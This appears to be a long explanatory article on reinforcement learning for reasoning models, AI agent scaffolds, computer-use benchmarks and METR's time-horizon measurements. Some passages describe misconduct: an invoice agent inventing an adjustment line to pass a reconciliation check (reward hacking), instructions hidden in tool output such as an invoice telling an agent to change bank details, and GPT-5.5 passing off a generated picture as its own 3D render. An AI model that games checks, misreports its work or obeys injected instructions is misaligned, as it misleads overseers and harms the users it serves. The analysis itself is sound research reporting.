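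They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, while a larger number stopped being solvable. When they concentrated training on problems with few or no successes, pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 53.3% for the base model to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On three other benchmarks, the change was less than half a percentage point. The experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters. It is also hard to measure whether a model can solve a problem at all, because one that it solves once in 500 attempts on average has only a 40% chance of being solved in any given set of 256.

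Training on a few examples from a stronger model had a larger effect. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems near the limit of a model's ability, where every attempt in a group often fails, so every advantage is zero. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on worked solutions to about 20 such problems, then went back to reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models could solve 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had not solved.

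This shows that training can extend a model's range, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can, because the missing ideas may have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can extend a model's range.

#### Evidence from inside the models

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that much of the gain from short training comes from putting answers in the expected format. A small model got 29 grade-school problems right only after training, but the base model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts. Much longer training did improve one model's reasoning, raising its score from 30.0% to 40.8% under a scoring rule that ignored format.

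Studies of models' internal activity also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) finds that training mostly strengthens patterns already present, but identifies 13 that seem to be new. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model tends to produce, but not how it represents arithmetic errors.

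The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because making existing skills more reliable can produce a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable subtasks lets models build complex solutions that the base model never produced. Suppose a task has 20 parts and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so even its pass@256 will be practically zero. If training raises each part to 95%, the model will complete the task 36% of the time, even though it has learned no new individual skill.

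This also explains why the base model matters. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already produces good solutions with reasonable probability. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus that training makes a model more consistent where it already succeeds and may produce new behavior near the limit of its abilities. That seems the best reading of the evidence, though most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than Astra.

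Greater reliability would be valuable for paid work even if Yue and colleagues were entirely right. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek's method raised one model's single-attempt accuracy on a mathematics test from 64.5% to 77.5% but lowered its pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%. If a job required solving ten such problems in a row, with one attempt at each, the base model would complete it about 1% of the time and the trained model about 8%. The base model's wider range would help only someone who could make hundreds of attempts and tell which one was right.

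### Checkable work and flawed checks

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can tell good output from bad in seconds. NVIDIA's training set for *Scaling Up RL* had 40,000 mathematics problems, 24,000 programming problems and 37,000 logic puzzles. Usable science problems were harder to get. NVIDIA started with 274,000, removed those without a retrievable solution, and used GPT-4o to check whether DeepSeek-R1's answer agreed with the recorded one, which left only 25,000. The largest gains came on puzzles, which software can generate and check in any quantity.

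In any field, a reward covers only what its check measures. Suppose the check for the invoice job is that the documents and the ledger agree after the agent's corrections. An agent could pass by finding the missing invoice and credit note, or by adding a line reading "adjustment, $3,500". If two of eight attempts invent an adjustment and the other six try honestly and fail, the two each get an advantage of +1.73 and the six each get −0.58. Training would then make the agent more likely to invent adjustments.

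Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI observed it when testing o1. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning problems because a model trained at large scale tends to exploit them, but it had no program that could judge whether a reply was helpful. It therefore trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies and used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer use led to reward hacking. Even an accurate check can miss a problem. NVIDIA's model at one stage began repeating its answer without stopping, so the researchers added a penalty for responses that did not end properly.

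A rubric is one way to reward work that has no single right answer. It lists separate criteria, such as whether the memo gives the correct gap and identifies the credit note, and a program or another model marks each one. If eight reconciliations all fail a pass-or-fail check, the model learns nothing from them. A rubric gives partial credit, so if one meets 11 of 24 criteria and the rest meet 6, that one gets a positive advantage. NVIDIA similarly trained a model on programming tasks by rewarding the share of tests that its program passed. When a model does the marking, the agent under training may learn to produce what that model scores highly instead of what the finance director needs, as with any reward model. Specific criteria should make this harder than a general question about which reply is better, but they do not rule it out.

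Companies have published little about how they reward models for professional work during training. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", including training to put only relevant context into documents, but it does not explain in its announcement how it scored the results.

Reinforcement learning is also slow on long agent tasks. DeepSeek did little of it on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and R1 improved only modestly on its predecessor in that area. If each task took an hour and each update used 512 attempts, a single update would require 512 hours of agent time. Much of that time could be wasted. If an agent succeeds at a task 1% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group fail in 85% of cases, and a pass-or-fail reward then gives the agent nothing to learn from. When an attempt does succeed, the same reward applies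 to every action in it, including any that were useless or harmful.

Models have kept improving at software tasks despite these obstacles. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified in January 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% that November. Software has an advantage over most office work because many projects already come with tests that can serve as rewards.

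## How a model becomes an agent

A reasoning model can write a command to run a program's tests, but the scaffold has to carry it out and return the result. An agent run repeats this exchange until the job is finished or the budget runs out.

### One bug fix from start to finish

Suppose the manufacturer uses a small program to total its supplier documents, and the total for November is $214,800. The bookkeeper knows it should be $212,400 and asks an agent to find and fix the mistake. A run might go as follows, with invented but plausible token counts.

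| Step | What the model writes | What the scaffold adds | Tokens in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nothing yet | General instructions, descriptions of the tools, the bookkeeper's request | 2,100 |
| Plan | A plan to reproduce the error, find the cause and test a fix; a request to search the code for "total" | The names of matching files | 2,400 |
| Read | A request to open one file | 100 lines of code | 3,650 |
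| Reproduce | A command to run the program on the November documents | The result, $214,800 | 3,750 |
| First fix | An edit that subtracts any document labelled "credit note" | The changed lines | 4,100 |
| Check | The same command again | The result, still $214,800 | 4,200 |
| Revise | The inference that no document had that label; a request to list the labels | "INV" and "CN" | 4,450 |
| Second fix | An edit that looks for "CN" instead | The changed lines | 4,800 |
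| Test | A command to run the program and all its tests | $212,400, and every test passes | 5,000 |
| Stop | A short report to the bookkeeper, with no tool request | Nothing, so the loop ends | 5,100 |

The first fix looked reasonable. The only sign that it had failed was the unchanged total, which entered the context because the model ran the program again.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold sends it the whole context every time. Over nine calls, it reads 34,450 tokens and writes about 850. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, the reading costs 34 cents and the writing 4 cents. If each step added 1,000 tokens, a 300-step run would end with 300,000 tokens in the context, but the model would have read about 45 million in total, at a cost of roughly $450. Providers reduce this cost by storing text they have already processed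 and charging less to reuse it.

### ReAct and function calling

The alternation of reasoning, action and result comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. They wrote the context at step t as

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where each o is an observation and each a is an action. Most earlier agents went straight from the context to the next action. ReAct allows another kind of output, a thought, which changes nothing in the outside world but becomes part of the context for the next step. In the bug fix, the inference that no document had the label "credit note" is a thought.

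The researchers gave Google's PaLM a few example runs written by people, without training it further. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, with tasks such as finding a sheet of paper and examining it under a desk lamp. With the best prompts, PaLM completed 71% of 134 games when it wrote thoughts and 45% when it didn't. When the thoughts could only restate what the model had observed and what remained to be done, it completed 53%, so planning and common sense accounted for much of the gain.

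Searching changed the kinds of mistakes PaLM made more than the number. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it got 27.4% right with ReAct and 29.4% with a chain of thought but no searches. Among the failures the researchers examined by hand, PaLM had invented facts or reasoning in 56% of those without searches and in none of those with ReAct. But 23% of the ReAct failures came from searches that found nothing useful, and 47% came from faulty reasoning, including loops in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions.

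*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's success. It attributes the results on tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the example runs in the prompt resembled the test tasks, and finds that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, hurt performance. If that is right, ReAct's scores were weak evidence of how well it would handle jobs for which nobody had written a similar example. The objection applies less to later models, which developers have trained to reason and use tools without examples in the prompt.

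ReAct's actions were ordinary text that the scaffold had to interpret. In *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI announced versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 trained to recognize when a tool was needed and to write the request in a fixed format. The developer describes each tool's purpose and gives its name and the information it requires, such as a file name and line number for a tool that opens files. The model fills in this information, and the developer's software carries out the request. This made small formatting mistakes less likely to stop a run, which was a real danger for loops like AutoGPT's.

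OpenAI warned in the same announcement that text returned by a tool could contain instructions that the model might follow. For example, a supplier could hide a line in an invoice telling the agent to change the bank details on file. OpenAI advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask the user for confirmation before the model sent an email or bought anything.

### Tools designed for a model

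*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) kept the model fixed and changed its tools. GPT-4 Turbo attempted 300 problems from SWE-bench. When it received files chosen by a search program and had to write the fix in one go, it solved 2.7%. With an ordinary Linux command line, where it could type commands and read the output, it solved 11.0%. With commands the researchers designed for it, it solved 18.0%, and the average cost of a solved problem rose only from $1.46 to $1.67.

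The new commands showed 100 lines of a file at a time and listed at most 50 search results. One command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result, and a checker rejected any edit that broke the rules of the programming language. The researchers then changed these features one at a time.

| Change to SWE-agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No checker for edits | 15.0% |
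| No editing command | 10.3% |
| 30 lines of a file at a time | 14.3% |
| The whole file at once | 12.7% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% |

A difference of three points is only nine problems, so the smaller effects could be partly due to chance. The last row is surprising because showing search results one by one, as programmers' editors do, worked worse than having no search commands at all. The model tended to go through every match until it ran out of money or context.

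The checker mattered because failed edits tended to lead to more failed edits. An attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failed edit. Runs that solved the problem took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21, so Yang and colleagues doubted that larger budgets would help much.

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also work from a command line, usually in the user's own project. Commands suit a language model because they and their output are text, and because one short program can compare sixty documents with a ledger. But much office software has no useful commands.

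### Screenshots and clicks

The agent operates such software through the screen. The scaffold takes a screenshot, the model replies with an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing some text, and the scaffold carries it out and takes another screenshot. OpenAI released a system of this kind, Computer-Using Agent, in 2025. The method adds a new source of error. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can identify the right button and still fail by clicking slightly to one side.

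Agents now do well on short tasks of this kind. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a version of the OSWorld benchmark, whose typical task takes a person about two minutes. The benchmark's successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent must follow a guide in a PDF, fill in an old reimbursement portal, find the right amounts in receipts and bank records, and copy the employee's details from an earlier report. An email that changes the claim may arrive while the agent is working, and the agent must ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the form.

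Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the average share of the points an agent earns. Strict completion requires the agent to pass every checkpoint in a task. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best results, with a partial score of 54.8% and strict completion of 20.6%, so its partial score on the tasks it did not complete must have averaged about 43%.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. The agents could mostly operate the software. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, or did not check their work.

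OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task. This is a partial score, so Astra did not necessarily complete 72.6% of the tasks. The result covers only tasks that work without internet access, and OpenAI estimated the time by simulation. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists two higher scores.

| System | Partial score | Strict completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | All 108 tasks, June 2026 version |
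| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not in OpenAI's announcement | Offline tasks, August version |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | $15.70 per task |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August version, with modified tasks and grading |

Anthropic's changes to the tasks and grading make its score hard to compare with the others. But even the model with the highest strict result left more than half of the tasks unfinished. Newer models have results on a different test, Agents' Last Exam, which has over 1,000 tasks from professional fields and lets agents use both the screen and the command line. On version 1.1, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 4 at 46.7%.

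Agents can often choose between clicking and writing code. The scaffold in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) offers both on the same virtual computer. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and other direct methods. This worked well when the data had a clear structure, but less well when a requirement appeared only on the screen. Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between direct methods and clicking. MiniMax M3, a weaker model, switched back and forth between approaches the most and scored zero on 45% of tasks.

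An agent can also cause damage while doing what the user asked. One agent published a project with a secret access key still in it. Another detected that the computer had 398 MB of free space and then downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. Newer models may cause such damage less often. In an internal safety test of computer use, OpenAI recorded bad outcomes in 2.4% of cases for Astra, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

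### What reasoning training added

In the first ReAct experiments, the model imitated thoughts that people had written. Yao and colleagues also tried a method similar to STaR's, training smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 runs that had ended in a correct answer. ReAct went from the worst of four methods for these smaller models on HotpotQA before training to the best afterwards. The trained model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the 62-billion-parameter model with every prompting method.

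Reinforcement learning strengthens habits that tend to produce good results. In the bug fix, the habits that mattered were planning to reproduce the error before editing anything, rerunning the program after the edit, and looking for a cause when the total did not change. A 2022 agent could do all this if its prompt contained suitable examples, but a reasoning model can do it in unfamiliar situations without them.

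ARC-AGI-3 gives some evidence of planning, because a model that guesses its way through an unfamiliar environment wastes actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, Astra did so on 96% of levels.

Astra's result depended heavily on whether its earlier reasoning stayed available. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% when an adapter preserved the model's reasoning from one call to the next. A model that loses its reasoning has to work out the rules again from the record of its actions. Losing old chains of thought may have helped in Sinha and colleagues' running sum, but in a game the model needs everything it has worked out so far.

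Training has also made it easier for users to redirect a model during a task. OpenAI says that its earlier models sometimes treated a message sent partway through as a new goal and lost track of the original request, and that Astra does this less. In Codex, Astra can ask the user a question and keep doing work that does not depend on the answer.

Models are still weak at noticing failures. The models analyzed in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes, although uncorrected mistakes were a major reason they failed. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning training, because newer models also differ from older ones in size, data and tools.

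### Changing the model and changing the scaffold

A benchmark score reflects both the model and its scaffold. Some experiments change only one of them. For example, Snorkel AI lists Astra twice on MBABench-2.0, once in Codex and once in ChatGPT.

| Held fixed | Varied | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent scaffold, 300 SWE-bench problems | GPT-4 Turbo; Claude 3 Opus | 18.0%; 13.0% |
| One action per step, OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8; Opus 4.7; Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5%; 13.9%; 8.3% |
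| GPT-4 Turbo, 300 SWE-bench problems | SWE-agent; ordinary command line | 18.0%; 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OSWorld 2.0 | Several actions per step; one | 18.2%; 13.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, MBABench-2.0 | Codex; ChatGPT | 15.8%; 7.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Reasoning kept between calls; standard setup | 99.9%; 62.7% |

On OSWorld 2.0, measured by strict completion, letting Opus 4.7 take several actions per step helped about as much as replacing it with Opus 4.8. The same change cut Opus 4.8's turns per task from about 190 to 103 and raised its completion rate by two percentage points. The benefit probably comes from needing fewer turns, since each turn adds delay and another chance for the screen to change.

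These are small tests. Astra's two MBABench-2.0 scores correspond to 16 and 8 tasks out of 101, and the gain for Opus 4.7 is about five tasks. The larger differences suggest that a scaffold matters most when it takes away something the model needs, such as a good way to edit files or its own earlier reasoning. A company that tests a model in one product may therefore learn little about how the model would do in another.

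### When a run outgrows the context window

Agents can now work on a task for far longer than any context window allows. In the MirrorCode benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), agents worked unaided for weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs. Scaffolds can keep such a run going in several ways.

The simplest way to keep an agent's context short is to discard old tool results. SWE-agent reduced all but the last five to a single line each. It solved 18.0% of problems this way and 15.0% when it kept everything, perhaps because old versions of a file are distracting as well as expensive.

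Another technique is compaction, in which the model summarizes the work so far when the context window is nearly full, and the run continues from the summary. The summary may leave out something that matters later. For example, a summary written after the bug fix might include "credit notes now subtracted" but not the fact that the files use the label "CN". If the agent later had to write a report on credit notes, it could search for the wrong label again. Repeated compaction increases this risk because each summary is based on the one before.

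An agent can also use files as memory, recording requirements, decisions and failed attempts and rereading them when needed. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in Codex that keeps notes across context windows and lets the model search earlier windows for details the notes omit. The feature preserves more than a summary does, but the model won't search unless it detects that something is missing.

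A main agent can also give part of the job to subagents, each with its own context window. For the invoice job, four subagents could check fifteen documents each and return lists of mismatches. The main agent would then read four short lists instead of sixty documents. But if one subagent mistook the credit note for an invoice and reported only the amounts, its list would not show the error.

Longer context windows reduce the need for all this, as long as models can find information in them. On a test where models had to find the right passage among eight similar ones in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%.

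### Learning from experience in EBR-bench

An agent's weights stay fixed while it works, so it can improve with practice only by carrying lessons forward in its context or notes. Epoch AI tests this with EBR-bench, in which agents repeatedly play an obscure card-based game called Earthborne Rangers. The tested section has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play through. Agents can take notes throughout, and only the last few playthroughs count.

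In the first results, reported in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's score of 20. The main tactical problem was fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue, and random play loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1, so they had about half as many rounds per day as the expert.

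The agents also rarely experimented. Players choose a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, but the agents kept choosing the same few. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so they had trouble applying good strategies as well as finding them. A more detailed guide later helped more.

Those results, published in July, are now partly out of date. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card. The best human player had used the same card, and earlier models had used it without discovering how much it could do. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it let players avoid much of the fatigue and travel that the game was supposed to test.

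To measure learning separately from initial skill, Epoch AI compares an agent's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two, counting the better of the last two playthroughs in each case. In July the difference was zero or negative. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Agents can thus learn something from practice, but the improvement soon levels off, since runs of 18 playthroughs added little more.

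Poor notes may be one reason. An outside audit in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often wrote down irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. Epoch AI declined to make agents reorganize their notes because it wants to measure whether they do so without being told.

The scaffold's settings can affect a model's score as much as practice does. When compaction began at 250,000 tokens instead of about 880,000, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Each difference equals between two and three objectives, about what most leading models gain from eight extra playthroughs.

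### A second agent as critic

Agents tend to overrate their own work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a worker-critic loop meant to counter this. The organization used the loop in 2026 to test agents on real freelance projects for its Remote Labor Index. One agent does the project. A second agent, the critic, acts as a demanding client who opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief. The first agent revises its work until the critic accepts it or the project reaches its spending limit, which was $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

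The critic has an advantage over a model rereading its own answer because it can inspect the finished files without first reading the reasoning that produced them. The benefit depends on how many faults it finds. Suppose 40% of drafts are acceptable, the critic never rejects a good one, and every revision has the same chance of success as the first draft. Using the recovery formula from the section on errors, 57% of the final versions will be acceptable if the critic catches half of the bad drafts, and 87% if it catches 90% of them. The Center for AI Safety says the loop improved results but does not give scores with and without it.

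A related experiment suggests that the critic misses many problems. The organization built an automated judge to decide whether a client would accept a project. Like the critic, the judge is an agent that opens the work in real applications. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted were not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. To catch this, a critic would have to open the 3D file and examine the model, but operating professional software is still one of the things agents do worst.

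## Measuring the length of task an agent can finish

Benchmark scores are hard to compare, because 80% on an easy test may take less ability than 20% on a hard one. METR, formerly ARC Evals, puts agents on a common scale by measuring how long each test task takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%.

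### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from single decisions to long projects.

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
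| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing stock trades about 30 times faster by moving its calculations to a graphics chip |

METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, gave them the tasks and timed them. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

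Agents then attempt every task several times (eight in the original study, six now), and an automatic check marks each run as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a one-half chance of success. The curve depends on the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two makes as much difference as going from ten to twenty.

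A 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can finish, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent can also run for days on easy work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The invoice job is somewhere in between, since four people could divide up the matching but one of them would have to explain the gap.

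An agent's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model had always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its chance of completing a randomly chosen task eight times out of eight would be about 33%, compared with 0.4% if every task had a 50% chance of success.

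### From two horizons to a 40-hour task

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, provides figures for a worked example. It gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, which together determine the whole curve of success rate against task length.

At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1. At 50%, they are even. Twelve hours is eight times 1.5 hours, so making the task eight times longer divides the odds by four. That gives 8^β = 4, and β = 2/3. For a task that takes a person 40 hours,

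P(success) = 1 / (1 + (40/12)^(2/3)) = 1 / (1 + 2.23) ≈ 31%.

The same curve gives 64% for a five-hour task. The invoice job also takes five hours, but METR's suite contains no bookkeeping, so 64% is not a forecast for that job.

All these figures are less precise than they look. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, also puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the slope is held fixed, that interval implies a success rate between 21% and 58% on the 40-hour task. Uncertainty about the slope would widen that range.

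The 80% figure also depends on the 50% one. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a curve with only two parameters cannot fit high and low success rates separately. If an agent gets better at tasks it usually fails, the curve flattens and the 80% horizon can shrink, even though the agent has not got worse at any task.

### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate but was four to six times shorter.

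Part of the growth came from agents recovering better when an action failed. Repeatedly trying an action that did not work caused 12 of 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1. However, o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including the first five in the table below. The last row uses Cotra's figures.

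| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not measured | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

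The estimated task lengths fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made progress look faster. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so some of the apparent acceleration is due to the choice of tasks. However, the original suite also showed faster growth after 2024.

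The new suite soon became too easy to measure the strongest agents precisely. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Cotra reports that, of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. When an agent can do nearly every task in a suite, the results can show that its horizon is long but can't give a precise length.

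Small decisions in the analysis then matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a correction in March shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already said that METR needed to build much longer tasks.

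Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced the longer tasks on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons double every 3.6 months in the updated results, and that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3 times at the original pace.

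After Time Horizon 1.1, the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown so far. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the old trend and projected that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in November 2026, it would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027.

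### Tasks that require judgment

The November update also tested agents on work in which feedback is slow or success is hard to define, and they trailed experts. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

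These weaknesses are unsurprising, since such work has no quick, automatic check that could be used to train models. A research team may need months to find out whether an evaluation measured anything worth knowing. The update's tasks are also a narrow sample, because METR chose them for their relevance to automating AI research. METR's own staff judged the designs.

Models have also improved at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design can just reach METR's standard and still not be one its researchers would use. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. There are only a few grades to compare, rather than hundreds of pass-or-fail results, so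 it is hard to tell whether models are closing the gap in months or in years.

### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord of Oxford University proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, he assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% horizon of h then succeeds on a task of length t with probability

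P(success) = 0.5^(t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row, so being able to start again the next day does not extend a one-day horizon to two days.

The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. In METR's first results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, which is close enough given the uncertainty.

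The assumption of a constant failure rate fits the Frontier Risk Report's figures less well. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon would be 3.9 hours, but the measured 80% horizon is 1.5 hours. Even a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours, the lower end of Cotra's interval, would imply an 80% horizon of 1.7 hours. The agent therefore fails on short tasks more often than it would if its failure rate were constant.

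Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate can change as a task goes on:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the failure rate declines. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and this persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the three curves give these success rates:

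| Human time | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 92% | 82% | 80% |
| 5 hours | 75% | 66% | 64% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 24% | 31% |

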